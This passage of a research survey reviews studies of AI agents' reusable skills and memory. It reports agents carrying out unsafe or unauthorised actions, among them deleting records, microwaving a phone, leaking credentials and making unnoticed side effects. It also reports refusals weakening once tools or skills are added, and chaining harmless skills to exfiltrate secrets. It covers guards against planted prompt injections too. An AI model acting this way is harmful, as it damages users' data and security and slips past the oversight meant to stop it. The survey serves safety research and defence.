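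Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *STRATA* that an agent with an ordinary memory scored −100 on a family of simulated science tasks that an agent without memory solved. They attribute such failures to the agent retrieving and copying steps for the opposite operation, such as heating instead of cooling. Their system links opposed procedures and warns the agent not to confuse them, which raised the agent's average score on the benchmark's 23 tasks from 78.7 to 96.7. However, it recognises opposites from a fixed list of two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete, so it would not warn the agent against confusing two deletion procedures.

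### Stating when a procedure does not apply

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured how strongly an unsuitable skill influences a model. Just before the model names a tool, they took the highest score of any wrong tool and subtracted the score of the right tool or of declining to act, whichever was higher. A positive margin means the model favours a wrong tool. In cases where a skill looked relevant but did not apply, the margin rose from 7.31 with no skills to 10.71 with two.

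The researchers then added four fields to each skill: when it applies, signs of risk, actions to avoid, and how to recover from a failure. The margin fell to 2.26, which still favours the wrong tool. Some of this drop came from the longer prompt, since two kinds of filler of the same length reduced the margin to 6.60 and 5.14.

Listing only the conditions for use raised one model's success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, from 46.4% to 53.6%, but lowered a larger model's from 66.1% to 60.1%. With all four fields and a repair step for failed actions, the rates were 57.1% and 76.2%. So a skill probably needs to describe its limits as well as its uses. For the deletion skill, a useful limit would be "do not use on data that nobody can recreate".

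Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, check such conditions before each reuse. Their system, SafeCache, stores answers, not plans. It returns text and carries out no procedure, so its results are only indirect evidence about agents. It works as follows:

1. Similar wording selects a candidate answer, but does not approve it.
2. SafeCache lists the conditions on which the old answer depends, such as the user's authorisation or a tool's result, and the corresponding facts of the new request.
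3. For each of the M conditions, it finds the fact that supports it best, with a similarity mᵢ between 0 and 1. The overall mismatch is D = (1/M) Σ(1 − mᵢ).
4. It looks separately for outright contradictions.
5. It reuses the answer, sends it to a verifier or generates a new one. A contradiction rules out direct reuse.

The separate search for contradictions matters because an average can hide a single decisive difference. If nine of ten conditions match perfectly but the tenth (that the records are disposable) fails completely, D is only 0.10. Removing this search raised the unsafe share of reused answers from 0.37% to 0.94% and lowered safe reuse from 40.2% to 31.9% of requests.

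They tested SafeCache on 3,225 pairs of old and new requests:

| Method | Requests safely served from cache | Unsafe share of reused answers | Time relative to no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, most cautious setting | 36.4% | 0.18% | 0.65 |
| SafeCache, most permissive setting | 40.9% | 0.42% | 0.61 |
| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% | 0.45 |
| vCache, strictest setting (0.99) | 38.5% | 0.82% | 0.61 |

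SafeCache looks far better than a loose similarity threshold, but a very strict threshold provides much of the same benefit. SafeCache cut unsafe reuse by a factor of about two to five compared with vCache's strictest setting. An agent following a plan would also have to repeat the check as it goes, because earlier steps can change the conditions for later ones.

### Whole tasks and parts of tasks

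A poor match is more likely when a skill contains too much of the task that produced it. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on three benchmarks, which covered app use, office work and data science. One agent saved a skill from each task, while another divided tasks into subtasks and saved a skill from each subtask. Both used the same prompt to write skills and retrieved five at a time, and each was also run with its memory switched off for comparison.

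| Source of skills | No skills | Written instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The 1.2-point loss from written whole-task skills is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but the 4.1-point loss from code is clearer. Even for a strong model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, code skills from whole tasks lowered the success rate on AppWorld from 68.1% to 52.3%, while code skills from subtasks raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%. In the deletion example, a whole-task skill would combine "select records by date", which would be useful for customer records, with "delete them without a backup", which would not.

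Feng and colleagues also propose predicting which skills will transfer by multiplying a skill's specificity (how closely it matches at least one task) by its abstractness (how evenly its relevance spreads over all tasks). Whole-task agents succeeded on 14.0% of tasks that retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and 24.5% of tasks that retrieved the highest-scoring ones. But the score uses the similarity of descriptions, so the deletion skill could score well on requests about customer data. Broad relevance also makes a skill more dangerous if an attacker planted it or if it contains an unsafe shortcut the agent learned.

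A skill can also fit one user's work and not another's. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for PDF files scored 6.2 to 11.7 points higher when the agent refined it for the professional role in which it was tested. Refining it for a different role lowered its score by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The agent may not notice the mismatch. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that remembered checks can create false confidence because the agent runs a familiar test and overlooks a new requirement. An agent that mistakenly deleted customer records, for instance, could confirm that none remained and report success.

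### When reuse costs more than it saves

The acceptable rate of wrong matches depends on how much they cost. Suppose each match saves s, a wrong match causes a loss L, and a share w of matches is wrong. The average gain per match is s − wL, so reuse saves money only if w < s/L. With a saving of $0.50 and a loss of $200, the limit is 0.25%, or one wrong match in 400.

SafeCache's rates of 0.18% to 0.42% fall on both sides of that limit. On a benchmark with eight kinds of request, Basu's method could serve 88% of requests from the cache, but 4.6% of those were wrong. If each hit saves $0.50, the method saves money only when a mistake costs less than about $11. On a harder benchmark, it avoided errors only at a setting so strict that it served 9 of 280 requests from the cache.

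Actual savings can be much smaller than $0.50. Agentic Plan Caching saved $2.17 on 200 FinanceBench questions, or roughly two cents per hit. At that saving, if a wrong hit cost $200, the limit would be about one wrong hit in 8,500. To be 95% confident of meeting even the limit of one in 400, an operator would need to test about 1,200 representative hits without finding an error.

An overall error rate can also mislead. If a cache handles 399 deletions of test records correctly and one deletion of customer records wrongly, its error rate is 0.25%, but that one error may cost far more than $200. The operator should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of action.

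If the agent can undo an action, the loss is often little more than the effort of noticing and reversing it. The loss from an irreversible action can be much larger. Reuse without a check breaks even when the fraction of cache hits that are wrong equals s/L, where s is the saving per hit and L is the loss per wrong hit. As L grows, this fraction approaches zero, so a cache hit alone should never authorise an irreversible action. When the task is to delete records, the agent can still reuse the steps that find and list them, then check the applicability conditions again before deleting anything. Suppose 1% of hits are wrong and each wrong hit costs $200. Unchecked reuse loses $1.50 per hit on average, even after a saving of $0.50. With a $0.30 check that catches every wrong hit, reuse instead gains $0.20 per hit.

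A check on whether a cached procedure fits the task has to finish before the agent starts an action that can't be undone. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) lets simulated robots act on cached plans while a language model reviews the choices in the background. The cache records the range of conditions in which each step has occurred, such as how many objects the robot was holding, and excludes a step when current conditions fall outside that range. If the model disagrees with a choice, it replaces the plan already under way. Across four benchmarks, this raised task success by 22% on average and cut running time by 65%. A robot that has picked up the wrong object can usually put it down when the correction arrives, but a correction comes too late if an agent has already deleted customer records.

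## Harmless skills and harmful requests

Suppose an employee has been paying refunds to a friend through the booking service and asks the agent to delete the records of those refunds. The agent has a current skill for deleting booking records, and its steps fit the request exactly. Earlier requests to delete records were legitimate, but the agent should refuse this one. The skill covers only how to delete records, not who is asking or why.

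*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmless skills add to this risk. The paper calls a skill benign if it describes procedures for legitimate purposes and contains no harmful goal or intentionally unsafe instructions. The deletion skill is benign by this definition, even when the employee uses it to hide the refunds.

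A reviewer can read a skill to check that it contains nothing harmful. But whether the skill is safe to supply also depends on which agent receives it and what people ask that agent to do, and the reviewer cannot learn either from the text. One skill in the study edits an image and posts it on social media. Its usage note requires only a source image, a desired change and a caption, so a request to doctor a stranger's photo would meet the requirements just as a request to make an advertisement would.

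In the paper's main example, someone asks an agent to microwave a cellphone. Without skills, the agent identifies the hazard and refuses. With a skill that gives general guidance for such tasks, it still recognises the risk but microwaves the phone anyway. The harm here starts with the request, but an agent can also cause harm on ordinary requests if it has saved an unsafe shortcut or combines skills that are harmless separately.

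### The same requests with and without skills

The harmful requests came from three benchmarks. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests agents that plan actions for a simulated household robot. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains explicitly malicious requests, such as to commit fraud or harass someone, for agents with simulated online tools. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long computer tasks, such as changing files and system settings, also with simulated tools.

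Zhang and colleagues paired each harmful request with a benign one for a related task. They gave every request to five models (Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano), once without skills and once with three. The system prompt, tools, permissions and starting state were the same both times.

Most of the skills came from successful runs of other benign tasks. A program removed failed steps and grouped the rest into sequences of two to five actions. GPT-5.4-nano then turned each sequence into a general skill with a title, a sentence on when to use it, two to six steps and a way to confirm success. For each new request, the system retrieved the three skills with the most similar embeddings.

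The main safety measure is the unsafe action rate, the share of runs in which the agent carries out at least one action that breaks a safety rule. These are the averages over the five models:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Benign accuracy, without → with skills | Unsafe action rate, without → with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 150 | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% |
| Online tools | 101 | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% |
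| Computer tasks | 65 | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% |

Overall, the skills raised both benign accuracy and the unsafe action rate by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe action rate rose for every model on every benchmark. Skills that experts wrote without any agent runs also raised accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7, so careless writing by a model does not explain the increase in unsafe actions.

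However, skills were not the main source of unsafe behaviour in these tests. The agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests with skills and 43.1% without them, so removing every skill would still leave about four-fifths of the unsafe runs.

### Why attack success rate misses some of the harm

Safety tests often report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the harmful goal. If the agent deletes half of the refund records before the database rejects the remaining deletions, the run counts as a failed attack even though half of the evidence is gone. The unsafe action rate includes this run because the agent carried out a forbidden action.

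Zhang and colleagues compared individual runs with and without skills. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent never completed the harmful goal. These 24 runs count the same as refusals in the attack success rate. For gpt-oss-20b on the online-tool tasks, the attack success rate stayed at 6.9% with skills added, while the unsafe action rate rose from 8.4% to 13.5%.

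An agent can also refuse only after it has acted, so a run that ends in a refusal may already contain a harmful action. Andriushchenko and colleagues check all of an agent's messages for refusals because some come only after several tool calls. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that agents refused more often over a whole task than at its first step.

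The counts of 151, 50 and 24 match the results of a single model, Qwen3-30B. Some runs also changed in the other direction, with 11 of 165 unsafe runs becoming safe. The balance differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe runs that became unsafe | Unsafe runs that became safe |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 28 of 43 | 5 of 107 |
| Online tools | 14 of 78 | 6 of 23 |
| Computer tasks | 8 of 30 | 0 of 35 |

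For the online tools, the split of 14 changes in one direction and 6 in the other could be due to chance, because 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. The increase in all five models makes chance a less likely explanation.

The unsafe action rate ignores severity, so a run with one minor violation counts the same as one in which the agent wipes a database. The two rates are most useful together because they measure both how often an agent commits a violation and how often it completes the task.

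### Which part of a skill has the effect

A skill makes the prompt longer, and extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the retrieved skills with random skills from the same library or with neutral, unrelated text of the same length. The average unsafe action rate was 53.4% with retrieved skills, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with neutral text. Retrieved skills had the highest rate for every model on every benchmark, so length alone does not explain the increase.

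Random skills gave almost the same average unsafe action rate as no skills (43.1%), but their effect differed by benchmark. They raised the rate on household tasks from 55.2% to 63.5% and lowered it on online-tool tasks from 24.7% to 18.6%. Household skills use a small set of robot actions, such as finding and slicing objects, so a random one may still be partly relevant. If the effect depends on relevance, better retrieval will make skills more useful for both benign and harmful requests.

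The researchers then removed parts of the matched skills. They also replaced each skill with the trajectory from which the model had distilled it. These figures are again for Qwen3-30B:

| What the agent received | Household robot | Online tools | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skills without the steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
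| Only the steps | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Original trajectories | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Removing the steps lowered the unsafe action rate on all three benchmarks, and on two of them the rate fell below that without skills. Removing the descriptions had mixed effects. The steps seem to account for most of the increase, although these versions of the skills also differ in length.

The original trajectories describe the same work as the skills but led to fewer unsafe actions. Distillation turns a record of what an agent did into instructions for what to do next. It also changes the wording, structure and length, and the experiment doesn't show which change matters. An agent that stores raw trajectories might be somewhat safer than one that stores skills, but it would have to read more text and would keep details such as customer names.

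Improving the skills for benign tasks made the problem worse. The researchers had GPT-5.4-nano revise the skills over 100 rounds on two benchmarks, using feedback from benign tasks. They accepted an edit only if it raised the average score on benign validation tasks by at least 0.01 and did not reduce the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. Compared with the initial skills, the final versions raised benign performance by 9.6 points, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 points and the attack success rate by 5.4 points. The acceptance rule did not penalise edits that made harmful tasks easier. A team that tunes its skill library only on ordinary work would also fail to catch such edits.

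### More ability or less refusal

These results have two plausible explanations. The skill may have enabled the agent to carry out a harmful request that it was already willing to attempt, or it may have made the agent less likely to refuse a request that it could already carry out. Better refusal training would help more in the second case, where the agent normally refuses without the skill, than in the first, where it never refused and merely failed.

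The unsafe action rate rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Refusal rates would help, and Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their benchmark to record refusals separately from performance on the tasks an agent does not refuse. Zhang and colleagues do not report refusal rates.

Several of their results fit the ability explanation. The skills improved accuracy on benign tasks, the steps mattered more than the descriptions, and agents completed more harmful tasks, raising the attack success rate by an average of 6.1 points. But the unsafe action rate tended to rise less where accuracy improved more, the opposite of what one would expect if ability were the whole explanation. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the two changes have a correlation of about −0.6. Nemotron-30B's accuracy on computer tasks rose by 23.7 points and its unsafe action rate by only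 1.2, while Mistral-24B's rose by 1.5 and 16.4. This is weak evidence, since the tasks differ and Nemotron-30B already acted unsafely in 65.5% of its runs.

The microwave example supports the refusal explanation, because the agent recognised the danger in both runs but refused in only one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its work. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points while successful attacks rose by only 20, so many of the requests the agent stopped refusing did not lead to a successful attack.

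Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for both causes. They gave seven models experience from benign tasks and read the cases in which a safe response became unsafe. In some cases, the experience had mainly restored the correct output format, so the agent could complete a task it had previously failed. These made up 0% to 17% of the cases on a web benchmark and 18% to 39% on household tasks, depending on the model. In the rest, the stored procedures had encouraged the agent to act. That larger group may include some gains in ability, because a general procedure such as "open, then place" also describes how to do something.

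Their control for length supports the same conclusion as their control with neutral text. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the web benchmark rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but only to 38% when extra system instructions of the same length replaced it.

Research on tool use suggests how an agent can detect that a request is harmful and still carry it out. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests both as conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model refused less often with tools. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 78.0%. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from benign requests, but refusal required a stronger signal of harm.

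Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced much of this effect to the structured format of agents' tool descriptions. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Tool descriptions in the usual format made harmful and benign requests harder to tell apart along the internal direction linked to refusal. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text restored at least half of the lost separation in the three models they examined, while a longer prompt without tools had little effect. The example skills printed by Zhang and colleagues also contain tool calls in a structured format, which may be one reason the steps had such a large effect, though nobody has tested this directly.

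Both explanations are probably partly right. Weaker refusal has better evidence because Shao and colleagues measured refusals directly, but they tested only one model and did not control for length. Repeating the skill experiment on the online-tool benchmark, with refusals scored separately, would show how much each contributes.

### Larger models and real requests

Four of the five models in the skill experiment have 20 to 30 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4-nano, is a small commercial model. Larger models may refuse more reliably, but they are not immune. On the web benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that workflows from benign tasks raised the attack success rate from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can also misapply what they remember. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that notes from harmless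 chores raised the rate of unsafe actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from near zero to between 35% and 81%, although the later requests in that study were ordinary.

A small test by Chen and colleagues, which bundled tool operations into skills, gave mixed results for larger models. With skills, GPT-5.1's rate of safe behavior rose from 10% to 70% when instructions were ambiguous, but fell from 70% to 10% when following instructions too literally was dangerous. Each figure comes from only ten cases, so the test shows little more than that skills can make the same model safer in some situations and less safe in others.

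The researchers also supplied all the harmful requests, so the results don't show how often an agent receives one in practice. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that skills have the same average effects in practice. Among 100,000 requests, skills would cause about 10 more runs with an unsafe action and about 10,300 more successes on benign tasks. An operator might accept that tradeoff for an agent that edits advertisements but not for one that can delete financial records. The rate of harmful requests would also rise if attackers learned that an agent was easy to misuse.

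### Checking each tool call before it runs

Removing the skills would also remove their benefits, so Zhang and colleagues tested a guard that leaves them in place. Before each tool call runs, a language model receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the proposed call and a description of the tool, but not the skill or the agent's reasoning. It allows or blocks the call, and a blocked call ends the run. If the guard fails or takes too long, it blocks the call.

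The results for Qwen3-30B were:

| Benchmark | Measure | No skills | No skills, guard | Skills | Skills, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Unsafe action rate | 71.3% | 38.7% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| | Benign accuracy | 62.2% | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Online tools | Unsafe action rate | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| | Benign accuracy | 69.2% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Computer tasks | Unsafe action rate | 53.8% | 16.9% | 66.2% | 20.0% |
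| | Benign accuracy | 50.8% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

For agents with skills, the guard lowered the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points and benign accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Agents with both skills and a guard were safer and more accurate than agents with neither. On computer tasks, however, the guard removed most of the accuracy gained from skills.

With the guard, the attack success rate on computer tasks fell from 55.4% to 3.1%, but one run in five still contained an unsafe action. In some of these runs, the agent did damage before the guard stopped it. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a language model also did part of the safety scoring and may have missed the same violations as the guard.

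Ending the run at the first blocked call may cost more accuracy than necessary. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, compared stopping the agent with telling it why a call looked unsafe and letting it continue. They tested GPT-4o on a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads:

| Safeguard | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
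| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

With feedback, the agent could drop the planted instruction and return to the user's task. Feedback would probably help less when the user's own request is harmful, since there is no legitimate task to return to, but it could still let the agent continue benign runs that the guard stops by mistake.

Operators could instead store examples of refusals alongside the skills. Zhao and colleagues found that this limited the rise in successful attacks, but the agents completed fewer benign tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Pan and colleagues had the model judge each request before starting work, using plain-text tool descriptions, and kept the usual format for carrying out the task. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models.

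All of these safeguards depend on some sign that a request is harmful. The online-tool requests are explicitly malicious, which makes them easier to recognise than a real attempt at concealment. The employee hiding refunds could ask the agent to delete 50 records by number, and neither the agent nor a guard could tell from the request that anything was wrong. To catch it, the system would also have to check who was asking and require approval for the deletion.

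## Side effects that appear only when skills run

A skill that is current, suits the task and serves a legitimate request can still do damage by making a change that nobody noticed the first time. For instance, when the agent first deployed the booking service, the developer checked only that the service responded.

A side effect is a change that a procedure makes to the world beyond its stated purpose. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of office agents, makes a closely related idea measurable. Let W be the set of changes an agent made during a run, and A the set of changes the user authorised, including routine bookkeeping. W \ A is then the set of unauthorised changes. Suppose the deployment started the new version, restarted the service and left a copy of the customer table in a temporary folder. The developer wanted the new version and the restart, so W \ A contains only the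 copy. The calculation works only if someone has written down A, but a skill's description usually just gives its purpose in a sentence or two.

The problem is older than language model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that a designer who asks for "task X" usually means X subject to common-sense constraints. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), there tend to be more side effects than anyone can list.

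Successful runs often have side effects. The office study tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. Excluding ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, lowers the share to 4.1%. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common where records or tools were linked to one another.

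*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on 150 coding tasks chosen to provoke the problem. Agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the harm being tested for. In one task, the user wanted a script that adds one file to the end of another and can safely run more than once. The agent's script produced the correct output, but it emptied the source file after copying it so that a second run would have nothing to add. An agent that saved this run as a skill would also save the step that empties the file.

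### Three ways a side effect escapes notice

The deployment skill could have a side effect of any of these kinds:

- *Written in the skill but unremarked.* One line copies the customer table to a temporary folder before the restart. Anyone who read the line would see this, but nobody has mentioned it to the user.
- *Dependent on the setting.* The skill restarts the service and everything that depends on it. On the day of the first run nothing depended on it, but now the payment system does.
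- *Produced only by a combination of skills.* A separate backup skill copies temporary folders to storage that the whole company can read. Together, the two skills expose the customer table.

A careful reader can catch the line that copies the table, but the restart is harder to judge from the text because its effect depends on what else is running. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026), which describes a system for testing skills in isolation, reports that many malicious steps become visible only when a skill runs with the files or stored state it expects. A reviewer can also find a contradiction between a skill's instructions and its code, but according to *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026), the text alone does not show whether the contradiction will affect the agent's work.

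A skill can also make an agent skip a step it would otherwise take. In a pair of runs from *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), the agent with a skill stopped at the skill's last step, while the agent without it went on to check its work.

### OpenSkillRisk

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, tested whether agents notice such effects in skills that strangers have published. They collected 175,891 different English-language skills from two public marketplaces. A pattern scanner and then two language models narrowed these to about 1,800 that looked like normal workflows but had unjustified risky effects. The researchers dropped skills that openly advertised a harmful purpose. After sampling and human review, 263 remained:

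- 139 obviously malicious skills, such as a monitoring skill that also collects the user's passwords and keys.
- 124 context-dependent skills, which are acceptable only with the user's specific permission. One organises internal documents into a guide and sends them to an outside service.

Each skill came with a harmless request, a folder of working files, invented credentials and simulated online services. The agent could always finish the task safely. The request usually named the skill, so the test did not measure whether agents could find it. A system prompt instructed every agent to put the user's goal before the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know of hidden risks. Agents without these instructions might do worse.

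The researchers ran 13 models in three command-line agent programs, in 15 combinations. A run counted as unsafe if the agent attempted the risky action, even if the sandbox blocked its effect. These are 11 of the combinations:

| Program | Model | Unsafe action | Warned the user | Warned and abandoned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 79.9% | 38.4% |
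| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| Claude Code | GLM 5.1 | 20.9% | 74.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| Codex | GLM 5.1 | 18.6% | 68.1% | 1.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Codex | DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.5% | 42.2% | 0.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.6% | 72.6% | 0.4% |
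| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

Across all 15 combinations, agents acted unsafely in 28% of runs on average. In about 85% of those unsafe runs, the agent gave no sign of noticing the risk. In the rest, it noticed the risk and went ahead, or warned the user too late. In 46% of all runs, the agent warned the user and then finished safely, which was the best outcome. In another 15%, the agent finished safely but said nothing, so the user would not know to remove the skill.

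The choice of model mattered more than the choice between Claude Code and Codex. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran in both programs, and each model's unsafe rate differed by only two to three points between them. Gemini CLI ran only Gemini models, so its higher rates could come from the program or the models. The Claude models probably account for much of the high share of abandoned tasks in Claude Code, since other companies' models abandoned only 2% to 11% of tasks there. Liu and colleagues attribute the high share to Claude Code itself.

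Agents acted unsafely more often with context-dependent skills than with obviously malicious ones, at average rates of 35.6% and 22.0%. The gap was widest for skills that collect private data, where agents acted unsafely in 54.8% of the context-dependent cases and 12.8% of the obvious ones. Skills that covertly changed how the agent makes decisions were the hardest to spot. Agents warned about these in 19% of runs and acted unsafely in about half. The skills themselves caused much of the harm, since three models had unsafe rates 20 to 34 percentage points lower when they repeated the context-dependent tasks without the skills.

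Liu and colleagues chose risky skills and built tasks to trigger them, so the 28% rate does not apply to ordinary marketplace skills. A language model judged the runs, and two other models agreed with its verdicts on danger in 89% and 79% of the context-dependent runs they rechecked.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

OpenSkillRisk tested one risky skill at a time. Some harm arises only when an agent uses several harmless skills together. Suppose an agent has three skills:

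- *Gather* copies all of a project's files into one folder on the same computer.
- *Compress* packs a folder into an archive.
- *Post* uploads an archive to a link that anyone can open.

A developer asks the agent to share the project with a contractor. A settings file in the project contains the database password. The agent gathers the files, compresses the folder and posts the archive, so anyone with the link can now read the password.

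| Skills used | Result | Password disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | Files stay on the computer, or the user posts an archive they chose | No |
| Gather and compress | The archive stays on the computer | No |
| Gather and post | *Post* accepts only archives, so nothing leaves | No |
| Compress and post | The agent shares a folder that the user chose and checked | No |
| All three | The agent shares every project file | Yes |

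A tester who tested every skill alone and in every pair would find nothing wrong. Each skill also has a legitimate use, since copying settings files is useful for a backup and a public link is useful for a brochure.

Some abilities allow harm when combined, such as reading the password file, packing it and sending it out. A skill passes review if it does not provide every ability in such a set. But an agent with several skills has all their abilities, which can include the full set even when no single skill provides it. Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents that cannot reach a forbidden ability separately may reach it when combined. The theorem does not establish how often real agents carry out such combinations.

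### "Runaway Reaction"

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, looked for harmful combinations among 4,000 public skills. They defined eight harmful outcomes, including stolen credentials, destroyed files and a hidden way back into the computer. For each outcome, they chose 70 pairs of skills that together supplied the abilities needed to cause it, 560 pairs in all. An agent then ran each pair in a sandbox, and a run counted as harmful only if the outcome occurred.

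In one pair, the first skill loads a project's settings, including its access keys, and the second sends data to a web address. Neither skill is malicious, but the agent passed the keys from the first to the second, which sent them to the web address.

| Request | How the researchers chose the pairs | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless task | Complementary abilities | 17.0% |
| Plain, harmless task | Descriptions related to the harm | 7.1% |
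| Plain, harmless task | At random | 3.1% |
| Task that helps connect the skills (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Complementary abilities | 27.9% |
| Task that helps connect the skills (GPT-4o-mini) | Complementary abilities | 9.7% |

The 27.9% figure should be interpreted cautiously because some of the requests that connect the skills are close to requests for the harm itself, such as one to install a script so that it runs automatically. The plain requests are better evidence about accidents, and among those, the random pairs are closer to what a user might install. Three commercial scanners each passed about 98% of the skills in the 560 chosen pairs, so scanning skills separately reveals little about what a pair will do. Harm became much more common when the researchers also edited the skills, and most of the edited skills still passed.

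Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) directly compare pairs of skills with single skills in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They built 150 pairs in which one skill finds a target, such as a file, and the other can act on it. Harm occurred in 0% of runs with only the finding skill, 1.4% with only the acting skill and 33.6% with both. Part of this gap follows from the design, since a skill that can only read can't change anything.

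### What the number of combinations means for testing

A library of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

| Skills | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

If the order of the skills matters, each triple has six versions, so 100 skills give 970,200 ordered triples. Even ignoring order, at one minute per run, testing every pair in a library of 100 once would take about three and a half days, and testing every triple once would take about 16 weeks. But a combination that causes harm in 3% of runs needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of showing it even once. Testing every triple 100 times would take about 31 years of computing time, for one model in one setting. A tester also cannot measure each kind of interaction separately and add up the results, since in *SkillFusion* (2026) three kinds of conflict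 together lowered success by somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects.

Screening skills takes far fewer resources than running them. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,520 public skills with abilities such as reading files and sending data, and listed ten dangerous combinations of abilities. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did. After a person reviewed 200 sampled matches, the researchers estimated that about 18% of all matches were real risks. For a library of 100 similar skills, screening would leave about 1,100 pairs to examine, most of them false alarms.

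They also propose a fast check at installation, which compares the abilities of the whole set before and after adding the new skill. It would catch the three-skill chain if "gather, pack and send" were on the list. But it warns only about dangerous combinations that the installed set lacked, so once a large library contains all ten, every later skill passes. An operator gains more by giving each agent only the few skills its job needs, or by restricting actions, such as sending files outside the company, for all skills.

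### Is this ordinary software integration risk?

Programs that work alone often fail together, and software engineers have studied such failures for decades. Wang and colleagues borrow their method from research on Android apps, where one study examined 13 million pairs. The underlying logic is the same for agent skills, because abilities combine in the same way whether a programmer or a model connects them.

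*One Skill Too Many* (2026) points out that an agent's model decides which component runs by reading descriptions in ordinary language. In most other software, a programmer fixes the order of the calls, and an integration test runs that order. An agent may choose a different order on another day or after a change of model. Using the same pairs of skills, Xie and colleagues measured harm in 0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% with DeepSeek-V4.

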